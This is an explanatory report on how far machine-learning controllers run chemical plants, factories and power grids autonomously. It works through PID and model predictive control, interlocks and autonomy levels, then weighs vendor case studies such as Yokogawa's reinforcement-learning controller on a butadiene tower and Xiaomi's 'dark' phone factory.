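# AI that runs factories and energy systems with little human involvement, and how it fails when nobody maintains it

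## How factories and power systems are controlled, and what autonomy means

Autonomous operation means running a chemical plant, a factory or part of a power grid for long periods with few human decisions. It grew out of automatic control, which is about a century old, and most of the equipment involved contains no AI. More recently, some companies have let machine-learning software choose temperatures, flows and power levels for months at a time. Judging a claim that a plant runs autonomously requires knowing how much the AI controls, and who maintains the AI and everything beneath it. Both depend on how the layers of control fit together, which the example of a single valve illustrates.

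### One valve on a heated tank

Suppose a plant needs to keep the liquid flowing through a tank at 80 °C. Steam passing through a coil in the tank heats the liquid, and a valve sets the amount of steam. A thermometer sends its reading to a controller, which compares it with 80 °C and moves the valve to reduce the difference. This cycle is a control loop, and 80 °C is its setpoint. The loop is needed because disturbances, such as colder incoming liquid or a drop in steam pressure, change the liquid's temperature. In its 2023 guide to industrial security, the US standards agency NIST describes control loops in general as having a sensor (here, the thermometer), a controller, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor.

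*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recounts that people once did this job by hand, with one operator for each valve. The first automatic controllers switched the steam fully on or off, which made the temperature swing. Engineers then tried opening the valve in proportion to the error (the gap between setpoint and reading). Suppose the valve opens 5 percentage points further for each degree the tank is too cold, and colder feed now requires 10 extra points of steam. The extra steam flows only while there is an error, so the tank settles just under 2 °C too cold. Operators had to correct that offset by hand until instrument makers added a term that keeps growing while any error remains. A term for the rate of change followed, and in 1939 Taylor Instrument introduced the first general-purpose controller with all three terms.

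This is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), and its whole rule fits on one line:

valve opening = *k*p × error + *k*i × accumulated error + *k*d × rate of change of the error

The derivative term gives the controller very little foresight. According to lecture notes from Lund University, it only extends the present trend in a straight line, over a time equal to *k*d divided by *k*p. If that time is 2 minutes, and the tank is 3 °C too cold but warming by 1 °C a minute, the proportional and derivative terms together respond as if the tank were 1 °C too cold.

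Most industrial controllers nevertheless use PID. A 2002 Honeywell survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97% of basic control loops used it, according to University of South Australia course notes. The survey is old, but *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still describes most controllers in the chemical industry as PID.

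On a real tank the temperature controller would often not move the valve itself. It would set a target for the steam flow, and a second, faster PID controller would move the valve to hold that flow. The inner loop then corrects a dip in steam pressure within seconds, before the liquid cools. Engineers call this cascade control, and it works only if the inner loop is clearly the faster one. Skogestad derives the margin by treating each loop as a simple lag that closes about 63% of a gap in one "time constant". With time constants τ1 for the outer loop and τ2 for the inner, the combined behavior follows from the roots of

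τ1τ2*s*² + τ1*s* + 1 = 0

and the system avoids oscillation only if τ1/τ2 is at least 4. Skogestad's rule of thumb is 4 as a minimum and 10 for preference. At about 3 or less the loops begin to fight each other. This matters for a neglected plant: a partly clogged valve passes less steam for the same opening, which slows the inner loop and eats into the margin, though nobody has touched the software.

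### The layers above the valve

Higher layers of control work the same way, and each sends setpoints to the layer below it. Skogestad's article in Control Global (2011) gives typical time scales for a chemical plant: seconds for PID loops, minutes for supervisory control, an hour for optimizing one unit, a day for the whole site and weeks for scheduling. A single plant may have thousands of loops in the bottom layer.

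The lower layers run inside a plant-wide control system, a network of controllers, servers and operator screens that covers one site. Assembly lines often rely on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run a stored program. Power grids and pipelines spread over long distances, so a control center polls their remote sites and sends setpoints back. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as example polling intervals. Some equipment must respond faster, such as the grid's protective relays, which have local programming and can act without an instruction from the center. A power station has its own plant-wide system, which exchanges data with the grid's control center so that generation follows demand.

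Many refineries and petrochemical plants run model predictive control (MPC) above their PID loops. The software uses current readings and a model of the process to predict the results of possible moves, then picks the sequence with the lowest score that stays within limits. It makes the first move and starts again with fresh readings. The score is usually the sum of squared distances from the target, plus a penalty on large moves. If one tank will need most of the steam at noon, MPC can warm another early, which a PID loop cannot do.

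Much of the financial benefit comes from this layer, because it can hold a process closer to its most profitable limits. A 2011 review by Craig, Aldrich and colleagues cites one vendor's figures of 3–5% more throughput and 3–5% less fuel from advanced control. But MPC depends on a model of the process, and Skogestad lists the cost of obtaining and maintaining that model as a disadvantage. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) notes that control suffers when the model represents the process poorly, so somebody has to validate and refine it regularly.

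Reinforcement learning can do without a hand-built model. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain it with a toy process that has a temperature and a concentration. At each step the controller picks an input, the process moves to a new state with some randomness, and a cost arises for missing the target or using energy. High coolant flow might take the temperature from medium to low 90% of the time and leave it unchanged the other 10%. From many such steps, often in a simulator before any on the real plant, the algorithm searches for a policy, a rule that maps each state to an input, with the lowest expected total cost. (Other writers speak of the highest reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

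Bloor and colleagues acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently guarantee that a process will be stable, or even that it will settle at its setpoint without an offset, a problem that instrument makers solved with the integral term. Its usual treatment of limits also keeps the process within them only on average, but exceeding a pressure limit even once can burst a vessel.

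So learned controllers tend to work with the older layers rather than replace them. In the applications that Bloor and colleagues survey, reinforcement learning tunes PID controllers, chooses setpoints for the layer below, or sets a schedule for an MPC that enforces the limits. One project used it to keep an MPC's model up to date as a catalyst lost activity. Large language models are mostly used at a higher level, in business systems, according to 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies.

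The top layer consists of the production schedule and the company's plans. Safari Books Online's *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy* describes corporate planners who make weekly, monthly or quarterly decisions based on demand forecasts, raw materials and past costs. For the tank, their decision means a change of product on Thursday and a new setpoint of 72 °C.

### Interlocks

The tank also needs an interlock, a device that none of these layers can overrule. A second thermometer, with its own logic and shutoff valve, cuts off the steam at 95 °C regardless of the controller's output. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have a formal version of this, called a safety instrumented system.

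The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety, says one reason to keep safety systems separate from ordinary control is to reduce common-cause failures. If the controller and the interlock shared a thermometer that read 20 °C too low, the controller would heat the liquid to 100 °C while the screen showed 80 °C, and the interlock would not trip. This reasoning applies to both PID controllers and AI, but separation matters more when the controller's behavior is hard to predict. NIST notes that some newer products combine control and safety in one system, though the safety part must still meet the international standard.

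An interlock covers only the hazards its designers thought of. It will not stop an AI from wasting steam or spoiling a month of product at a safe 70 °C. It also sits idle for years, so a seized shutoff valve goes unnoticed. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore treats periodic testing for dangerous hidden faults as good practice, and somebody has to carry out those tests.

### Fixed automation and learned controllers

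For decades, pumps, boilers and relays have run for long periods without an operator, following rules that people write and only people change. If a plant runs for a year with nobody in the control room, that is therefore weak evidence that it uses AI.

A learned controller gets its rule, or the model behind the rule, from data. An engineer can read a PID rule and work out how the valve will move at a temperature the plant has never reached, but nobody can be confident in a fitted model under conditions that were missing from its data. *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, Wiese's article in the house journal of the equipment maker ABB, reports the usual objection that a control loop is deterministic and machine learning is probabilistic. That difference seems less important, because a trained network with frozen weights can give the same output every time it gets the same readings.

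The boundary between fixed automation and learned control is blurry, since conventional model predictive control (MPC) typically uses a model that engineers fitted to experiments on the plant. That model ages for the same reason a learned one does, so the long record of MPC is a better guide to learned controllers than the record of plain PID. Fixed automation also needs upkeep. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) reports that 50% of the PID loops in a typical plant have degraded performance after six months. The figure is probably a rule of thumb, given how round it is, and degraded loops still run, though less well.

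### Advisory and closed-loop mode

Suppose a learned controller computes that 78 °C would be enough today and would save steam. In advisory mode, the number appears on a screen, and an operator enters it or ignores it. In closed-loop mode, it goes straight to the temperature controller as the new setpoint. The PID loop and the interlock work the same way in both modes, but closed-loop mode removes the operator who might have noticed that 78 °C is wrong for this week's thicker product. Months of good advice are therefore poor evidence of how the system will perform in closed-loop mode, unless someone also counted the recommendations that operators refused and checked what those would have done.

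The term "closed loop" can mislead. NIST, like control engineers generally, uses it for any arrangement in which the output feeds back to the input, so an ordinary thermostat is closed loop. "Open loop" equipment runs on established settings. When a company announces "closed-loop AI", it should mean that no person approves each change, but this is worth checking.

### Levels of autonomy

Several scales of industrial autonomy exist. A useful one comes from WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use process automation, and so from the buyers of the equipment instead of its sellers. Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, in *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, a 2025 article, set it out as a revision of levels that the consultancy ARC proposed in 2020. In outline:

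| Level | What runs by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1–2 | Conventional automatic control | Monitor the process and intervene when necessary |
| 3 | Selected units, within defined operating conditions | Intervene when a unit leaves those conditions |
| 4 | Selected units, from one planned shutdown to the next | Attend to the remaining units |
| 5 | All units, from one planned shutdown to the next | Mostly maintenance, during the planned shutdowns |

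Litjens and colleagues describe an imaginary chemical company moving up the scale. It starts at level 2 with traditional control and reaches level 3 by adding MPC and similar methods. At level 4, it adds automation that recognizes whether the plant is starting up, running normally or shutting down, and responds accordingly. At level 5, the plant also switches to backup sensors when an instrument fails and readjusts its own control loops as conditions change. The company can reach level 4 without machine learning. The level measures how seldom people have to act, regardless of whether AI or ordinary logic acts in their place.

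A level also means little unless it is clear what it applies to. ARC Advisory Group notes that different parts of one plant are likely to be at different levels. In a hypothetical plant with five units, the distillation column might run from shutdown to shutdown without an operator, which is all that level 5 requires of any single unit, while the other four need people to load powder, take samples and clear filters. The plant as a whole would be at level 4 at most, since level 4 requires autonomy only in "selected" units, and even level 4 would overstate the plant's autonomy.

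Counting functions is a cruder way to measure automation. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) quotes the international vocabulary standard, which defines the degree of automation as the number of automatic functions divided by the number of all functions. Say the column has 40 functions, all automatic, and the other units have 160, of which 60 are automatic. The column scores 100% and the plant scores (40 + 60)/200, or 50%. But the ratio ignores how often people have to act, so a filter that someone clears every hour counts the same as a valve that someone turns once a year.

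### Unattended and unmaintained

Even level 5 includes maintenance. Nobody works in the control room, but people return at each planned shutdown to repair and replace equipment. Such a plant is unattended, meaning that nobody is present or watching while it runs. In an unmaintained plant, nobody repairs equipment, calibrates sensors, updates software or retrains models, and no level of the scale describes this. Remote sites on grids and pipelines can be empty but still maintained. NIST describes them as often having remote access, which lets operators diagnose and repair faults from elsewhere.

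Company language tends to hide this. Litjens's *Introduction to Autonomous Operations* explains that WIB's members count equipment maintenance as part of "operations", so readers could take "autonomous operations" to mean that a plant maintains itself. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) summarizes a stricter test from the researcher Kaber. Kaber treats autonomy as different in kind from a high degree of automation, and measures it partly by how much a system demands of its environment and the people who work with it. A tank that runs for a year without an operator but needs a technician every month scores well on automation but less well on this measure of autonomy.

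Five things on the tank need such attention.

- The model. An MPC or learned controller fitted to last year's process loses accuracy as the feed changes or a catalyst weakens. Engineers have to fit it again on newer data, which machine-learning people call retraining and control engineers call re-identification.
- The sensors and records. A thermometer that drifts by a degree a year shifts the true temperature by a degree a year, and the screen goes on showing 80. The same wrong readings then enter the records that engineers use for the next retraining.
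- The software. NIST explains why patches come late in industry: the vendor and the plant owner both need to test them thoroughly, and the owner has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead.
- The machinery. Scale builds up on the steam coil and the valve wears. Feedback hides this for a long time, because the integral term simply opens the valve further to hold 80 °C. Then the valve is fully open, there is nothing left to give, and the temperature begins to fall.
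- The people who can take over. An operator who has not run the tank by hand for two years may need a while to remember how far to open the valve on a cold morning, and the plant may have let the last person who knew retire.

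## Checking what AI runs in factories and process plants

Nearly every public account of an AI-run plant comes from the company that sold the AI or the company that bought it. In these accounts, "autonomous" can describe two valves on one tower or most of a refinery unit. Five questions help establish what a particular claim means.

- What does the AI adjust? If its output goes to a planner or an operator, it adjusts nothing by itself.
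- How long has it run without a takeover? A controller can be "in continuous use" for a year in which operators switched it off every week.
- Who can stop it, and what takes over when they do?
- Who maintains the model, the instruments and the machinery?
- Who reports the result, and who paid for the report?

The fullest answers concern one distillation tower in Japan.

### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

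ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi. (The business belonged to JSR until April 2022, and early reports use that name.) One of its raw materials is butadiene, which the tower separates from other hydrocarbons that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid in the tower has to stay near a set level to keep the product pure. The heat comes partly from steam, which is expensive, and partly from the waste heat of other processes, which is cheap but varies. Rain or snow can also disrupt the tower's operation by suddenly changing the air temperature.

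The plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate this with conventional and advanced control. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers the talk he gave at the 2026 user conference of Yokogawa, the control-equipment maker that supplied the AI and sponsored the article.

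The two companies began work in August 2020. They built a simulator of the plant and used reinforcement learning to train a control model on it. Engineers compared the model's actions with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. Yokogawa (2022) also lists a check of whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. If engineers found the model's behavior hard to explain or saw no clear energy benefit, they trained it further.

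The AI then ran in advisory mode for six months, and operators typed the valve settings they accepted into the plant's control system. On January 17, 2022, the team switched to closed-loop mode for 35 days (840 hours). Sakura reports no manual takeover in that time and no product outside its specification. Operators making one round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds over the same period.

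Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the project had to achieve at least 30 days under AI control before a scheduled shutdown, and that the run ended when annual maintenance was due. The 35 days, all in one winter, therefore don't show how long the AI could have run before failing.

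The tower also had human operators, whose role Yokogawa describes as monitoring, with "basically" no intervention. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. Sakura reports no takeover, so they evidently left it on. A more nervous crew might have stopped the same controller and so produced a worse record.

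Sakura's principle was that the AI should never be the only safety barrier. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, rule-based limits constrained the AI's moves, and operators could easily have stopped it and returned to conventional operation at any time.

Yokogawa's share of the work included maintenance, which Hasegawa describes as preparing the unit's instruments and control equipment, so the AI presumably started with sensors in good order. After the run, people serviced and modified the plant. Then, in April 2022, a new version of the model went into service. Yokogawa had revised it to make it more stable, using data analyses from ENEOS Materials.

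Other accounts from the supplier are hard to reconcile with this. Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that the same model could be used after the shutdown. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* that the model resumed without retraining. Perhaps the old model would still have worked and the engineers preferred a better one. Even so, the following year's results come from a model that people had just revised.

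Those results are stronger evidence than the 35 days. Over about a year, the outside temperature varied by roughly 40 °C and the composition of the feed changed daily, yet the process stayed stable and used about 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By September 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and Sakura reports no problems with the model. This suggests that a learned controller can last for years in a plant that people maintain, but it doesn't show whether one would last without that maintenance.

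The sources also describe the 40% saving differently. Yokogawa compares the steam used with what operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, while Donepudi and colleagues give the same percentage for the steam consumption of the whole column. Because the comparison is with hand operation, it is unclear how much of the saving comes from reinforcement learning itself. The plant's staff point out that the AI can work both valves at once and a person cannot. Some of the saving may come from that alone, and any controller able to coordinate the two valves would have captured that part.

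The staff said the model stays within 5% of the target level. They wanted to get within 2% and were preparing another version. If it performed worse than they hoped, they could go back to the current one.

The detailed accounts come from Yokogawa, its customer ENEOS Materials, or trade publications relying on them. Yokogawa's claim to a world first rests on its own survey. The most persuasive evidence that the system works is probably that ENEOS Materials, which has to use the butadiene, has kept it running for four years.

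### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the tower's algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Research on closely related algorithms explains most of how it works.

The oldest part is dynamic policy programming. A simple reinforcement learner estimates the value of each possible move, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on, and switches to whichever move looks best. With little data the estimates are often wrong, and a sudden switch can send the learning off course. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) therefore adds a penalty for departing from the previous policy. Each new policy then becomes the baseline for the next. In simplified form, one round of learning gives

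new probability of a move ∝ old probability × exp(*η* × estimated value of the move)

where *η* sets how fast the policy may change, and the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose the controller starts out equally likely to open or close a valve, *η* is 1, and opening comes out 1 point better in every round. The probability of opening rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. If the first estimate was a fluke, later rounds can correct it before the controller has committed itself.

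The kernel, a measure of similarity, lets the algorithm learn from few samples. If the controller has tried the same valve move with the tank 48% full and 52% full, it can estimate the result at 50% from those two trials, giving more weight to closer matches. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017), a doctoral thesis at the Nara institute, used this method to control a robot hand. The hand learned to unscrew a bottle cap in a small number of rounds, although the task had 32 numbers describing the situation and 625 possible actions.

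A large plant has far more possible actions than that. Ten valves that can each open, close or stay put have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of actions. The factorial part splits this set up so that the algorithm deals with closer to 30 separate choices. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a related algorithm with the same feature on a commercial simulator of a chemical plant. The algorithm learned a stable policy that performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller, which is a respectable result but doesn't suggest that the older methods are obsolete.

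Hasegawa says that learning to control the tower took about 30 trials on the simulator. In remarks published by Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, credits the reduction in trials with making reinforcement learning viable as a product. The number of trials doesn't include the work of designing the reward function, which Matsubara has also called the key to reinforcement learning. Writing a good one requires engineers who know the process. For the tower, they had to balance a steady level against product quality and the use of waste heat. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant whom Purdum interviewed for *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), says the scheme also relies on punishment. Engineers set boundaries, and the algorithm incurs a penalty as it moves away from the desired result.

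The controller appears not to learn between revisions once it is in the plant. It responds to new sensor readings, as any controller does, but its rule for responding stays the same. In the procedure Donepudi and colleagues describe, the customer supplies two years of process history, software builds a simulator from it, the algorithm trains on the simulator, and the customer installs the finished model. At Yokkaichi, too, the model learned on a simulator, and the known improvement came when engineers prepared a new version. Donepudi and colleagues liken the controller to an engineer who never sleeps and is "constantly learning", which seems misleading.

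The supplier's claims about speed should also be checked. Donepudi and colleagues complain that conventional advanced control takes seven to eight months to implement. Gopalakrishnan told Purdum that modeling for FKDPP can be faster, but that a deployment, including testing and validation, takes about one to two years.

### Two refinery units and a gas plant

ENEOS Corporation, the group's oil refiner, has a separate project with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, at its Kawasaki refinery. The AI there is not FKDPP, but the cases are easy to confuse because one of the two units also handles butadiene. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia does use FKDPP. The companies have published the following.

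| Unit | What the AI adjusts | In use since | Run length published | Savings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi butadiene tower | 2 valves | January 2022 | 35 days without a takeover | About 40% less steam |
| Kawasaki butadiene unit | 9 valves | January 2023 | Two-day trial in 2021 | No figure |
| Kawasaki crude oil unit | 13 valves | January 2024 | No figure | No figure |
| Fadhili acid gas removal | Core process of the unit | Announced October 2025 | No figure | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |

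The crude oil unit is the most ambitious of these. It does the first big separation in a refinery, splitting crude oil into fractions by boiling point, and it has to cope when the refinery switches from one crude to another. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the AI monitors 930 sensors and controls 24 key operating factors. With 13 valves, the AI can generally hold at most 13 quantities at exact targets in steady running, so it must let the others move within acceptable ranges and keep trading them off against each other. Experienced operators used to do this, and it is much harder than moving two valves to hold one level.

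The evidence is much thinner, however. Preferred Networks reports greater stability and efficiency than manual operation, but gives no figures for either. "Continuous autonomous operation" since January 2024 could mean that operators have never adjusted the 13 valves themselves, or that they take over at every difficult switch of crude and hand back control afterward. The same uncertainty applies to the butadiene unit, where the AI monitors 13 factors and uses 363 sensors, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* confirms that both units are in regular operation, so the AI is at least past the trial stage. A count of operator takeovers, with the reason for each, would be more useful than a count of sensors for judging how independently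 the AI runs the units.

At Fadhili, the AI controls the removal of acid gases, such as hydrogen sulfide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and heat from steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Circulating less amine saves steam and pumping power, so the three savings in the table probably come largely from this one change. Circulating too little leaves acid gas in the product, so operators tend to circulate somewhat more than necessary.

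Yokogawa (2025) describes several FKDPP agents that work together, each trained on a simulator. The partners introduced them in three phases, starting with parts of the process. Yokogawa connected them to the plant's existing control system so that that system's safety functions would still apply. The company claims a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, so some apparently remains, and it called the results initial because a detailed evaluation was still under way. Until someone publishes that evaluation, Fadhili is mainly evidence that a second large company was willing to run FKDPP in closed-loop mode.

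More plants may follow, because the software is getting easier to buy. Yokogawa began selling AI control as a standard function of CENTUM, its plant-wide control system, on November 19, 2026, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). It is unclear how many customers will turn it on.

### Factories without lights

In assembly manufacturing, a "lights-out" or "dark" factory is one that needs so few people on the floor that it could run with the lights off. The classic example is FANUC, the Japanese robot maker. Press reports from the early 2000s described its robots building other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. Robots of that period followed fixed programs, with no learned control. A factory described as lights-out may also still need workers to come in each morning to clear jams, change tools and load material.

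Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, Beijing, is now the most discussed example. It opened in July 2024 with 11 production lines and can make 10 million phones a year. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* calculates that this is one phone every 3.15 seconds at full capacity, and adds that some people remain for tasks such as supervision and maintenance. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* is therefore wrong about both the production rate and the absence of workers on site.

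Xiaomi's own claim seems to be narrower. According to Business Today's *'So much to learn from China!'*, the company says the factory runs around the clock without human *production* workers on the shop floor. There could still be a fair number of technicians in the building. The published figures describe machines, so the number of people is unclear. LM Neuquén's *Cuánta energía utiliza la "Dark Factory" de China que opera sin parar* cites Xiaomi's 2024 annual report for an automation rate of 81% and a total of 3,064 pieces of equipment. The 19% that isn't automated could need one visit a day or a permanent crew.

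In the factory, Xiaomi's software platform handles scheduling, camera inspection, the movement of parts and maintenance alerts. A newer system called iBrain tunes assembly settings by itself and has cut the time to clear a fault from two hours to three minutes, according to Jin (2026), in *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее*. If so, most of those faults were presumably fixed through diagnosis and changes to settings, because replacing a worn part would probably take longer than three minutes.

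Similar caution applies to *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), a report by People's Daily Online, the Chinese state newspaper's website, on a visit to a machining plant at ten at night. Driverless vehicles carry parts to more than ten large machine tools, and hardly anyone is in sight. A plant that can work through the night on parts people prepared during the day is useful, but this one has shown only that it can run for a night.

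The newest robots have even shorter records. In November 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) presented eight hours of sorting parts as a milestone, though this is an early trial compared with Yokkaichi's 840 hours. The robots' success rate had risen from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. At one part a minute, a 98% success rate would leave someone to deal with about ten failures per shift.

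### Tesla's retreat

Tesla planned to build its Model 3 car on an exceptionally automated line in Fremont, California, but later removed some of the automation. It had aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, and by the spring of 2018 it was making less than half that. In April Elon Musk, the chief executive, told CBS News that the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it had not worked. On Twitter he called excessive automation "a mistake" and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached its target at the end of June, six months late, with the help of a simpler assembly line in a large tent, staffed largely with people.

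This was conventional automation, so it doesn't show how well machine learning would do, but the reason for the retreat still applies. A robot that repeats one motion does badly when a part is soft, slightly out of place or different from the last one, and final assembly is full of such parts. People adjust to that variety without being programmed to. Process plants have an advantage because their liquids and gases stay in pipes.

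### The Siemens and Nvidia project in Erlangen

Siemens and the chip company Nvidia hope to deal with variety at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. In a joint statement in January 2026, they said they aimed to build the world's first "fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", with Erlangen as the blueprint. In October they showed the first results. Cedrik Neike, a member of the Siemens board, estimated that companies had so far managed to automate 30 or 40% of a factory and that AI would make 70 or 80% possible, according to dpa's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen* (2026). The higher figure is a forecast for factories in general, and Siemens has not reported reaching it in Erlangen.

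One of the two applications prepares the cameras that inspect circuit boards. The boards change often, and each time somebody had to teach the inspection system by hand what a good one looks like, which took several hours and stopped production. Now the software uses the design data to generate realistic pictures of good and faulty boards before the first real one exists, and the inspection system learns from those. Siemens claims that this cuts the engineering work of preparing production of new boards by up to 85%.

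The other application plans production. When an order arrives, an AI agent draws up several schedules and shows planners how each would affect the factory's performance targets. The software checks a proposal on a digital twin, a simulation of the whole plant, before anyone puts it into effect, according to Habertürk's *Siemens ve NVIDIA'dan otonom üretim ortaklığı*. A person then settles the plan in dialogue with the agents, an arrangement known in process control as advisory mode. Language-model agents elsewhere in industry often work the same way. For example, those Emerson (2026) announced in December for process simulation and refinery planning carry out tasks that a user directs.

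About 1,000 people work at Siemens' Erlangen factory, which uses more than 100 AI algorithms, according to RTTNews' *Siemens Partners With NVIDIA On AI-driven Factories* (2026). Siemens plans to spend 500 million euros on expanding the site by 2030. It reports savings in engineering hours and planning costs, but has given no figure for how long any part of the factory runs without a person stepping in.

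## Checking what AI runs in power grids, power plants and oil fields

Operators of a distillation tower usually have minutes to react, but on a power grid the time available for a decision ranges from less than a fifth of a second to a day. Electricity is hard to store on a large scale, so generation has to match consumption continuously. Grid companies automated the fastest tasks long ago because people couldn't keep up, and those tasks still involve the least AI. Learned systems are mostly used where there is time to check their output, or where the main harm from a mistake would be financial.

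| Time available | Task | What usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of a second | Disconnecting a faulty line | Fixed rules |
| Seconds | Correcting the grid's frequency | Fixed rules |
| Minutes | Isolating a local fault and restoring supply | Fixed switching logic or a dispatcher, sometimes with AI |
| Minutes to hours | Charging batteries and selling their power | Learned forecasts and conventional optimization, within limits that people set |
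| Up to an hour | Relieving an overloaded substation | A dispatcher, sometimes with a plan drafted by AI |
| A day | Forecasting and scheduling | Learned forecasts, conventional optimization and planners |

### Protection and frequency control

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a circuit breaker has to disconnect the line before the surge of current damages equipment or disturbs nearby generators. A protective relay triggers the breaker. One common type estimates the distance to the fault by dividing the voltage by the current. Suppose a 50 km line has an impedance (resistance to alternating current) of 0.4 ohms per kilometer. In normal operation, 127,000 volts and 500 amps give 254 ohms. A short circuit 30 km away lowers this to 12 ohms. Engineers have set the relay to trip immediately below 16 ohms, so it opens the breaker.

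The relay doesn't learn from data, but it still needs upkeep. New lines and solar farms change the currents that flow during a fault, so somebody has to recalculate its settings.

Frequency control has a few seconds. European and Chinese grids run at 50 hertz, and if a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Each generator on frequency duty then raises its output by a fixed rule:

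extra output = rated output × (frequency drop ÷ 50 Hz) ÷ droop

A generator's "droop" setting, often around 5%, determines how much its output changes when the grid's frequency changes. At 5%, a 500 MW generator adds 20 MW when the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. Generators across the grid respond this way at the same moment without communicating, and batteries can follow a similar rule even faster.

This is proportional control, so it leaves an offset, as it did on the heated tank, and the frequency settles a little below 50 Hz. A slower loop in the control center, called automatic generation control, removes the offset by sending new setpoints to selected power stations every few seconds, without a dispatcher's approval. This fully closed-loop arrangement is decades old, and a vendor who advertises grid software that "responds in seconds without human intervention" may not be describing anything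 newer.

### Isolating a fault and restoring supply

Local networks allow more time. Suppose a 10 kV cable feeds a row of streets through switches A, B, C and D, and a digger cuts it between B and C. The breaker at the substation trips, and the whole row loses power. Only the sensors at A and B registered the surge, so the fault must lie between B and C. Software opens those two switches and recloses the breaker, which restores power to the streets before B. It then closes a link to a neighboring cable to supply the streets beyond C, if that cable has spare capacity. Engineers call this self-healing, and ordinary logic can do all of it.

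In Shenzhen, self-healing restores 10 kV equipment in 1.5 minutes on average, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). The newspaper calls this an improvement of more than 95% on manual operation, which implies about half an hour by hand. This year the city's grid company also began using Lingxi, its large AI model for dispatching, in setting the restoration strategy. Self-healing can be quick without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from Lingxi. Perhaps the model helps choose a restoration plan and fixed logic then works the switches. Even so, a minute and a half leaves little time for a person to review the plan, so this is probably the closest Shenzhen comes to closed-loop AI on the network itself.

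### How a battery trader turns forecasts into bids

Grid batteries earn money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Software such as Tesla's Autobidder, which trades for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, does this automatically.

Take a battery that can deliver 100 MW and store 200 MWh. The software first forecasts prices, from weather, expected demand and past behavior of the market: say $20 per MWh around noon, $60 at four o'clock and $120 from seven. It then searches for the schedule with the highest value of

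revenue from sales − cost of purchases − wear on the battery

subject to the battery's limits on power and stored energy. If 15% of the energy is lost between charging and discharging, the battery has to buy about 235 MWh to deliver 200. At noon that costs $4,700. With wear at $10 for each MWh delivered, selling from seven o'clock leaves a profit of about $17,300, and selling at four leaves only $5,300.

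The software then turns the schedule into bids. At four o'clock it offers the stored energy at $120, the price it should earn later, rather than refusing to sell. If a power station then fails and the price jumps to $300, the market accepts the offer and the battery discharges early. In Australia, the market operator's computer processes the bids every fiveminutes and sends each battery a target, which the battery's own controller follows. An owner can spread a battery's capacity over ten price bands and move quantities between them as forecasts change. The software then repeats the process with new prices, much as MPC does with new readings.

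Machine learning mostly improves the forecasts. Conventional optimization searches for the best schedule, and the battery's own protection follows fixed rules. People decide how much wear and financial risk to accept, but nobody has to approve each bid, so this counts as closed-loop mode.

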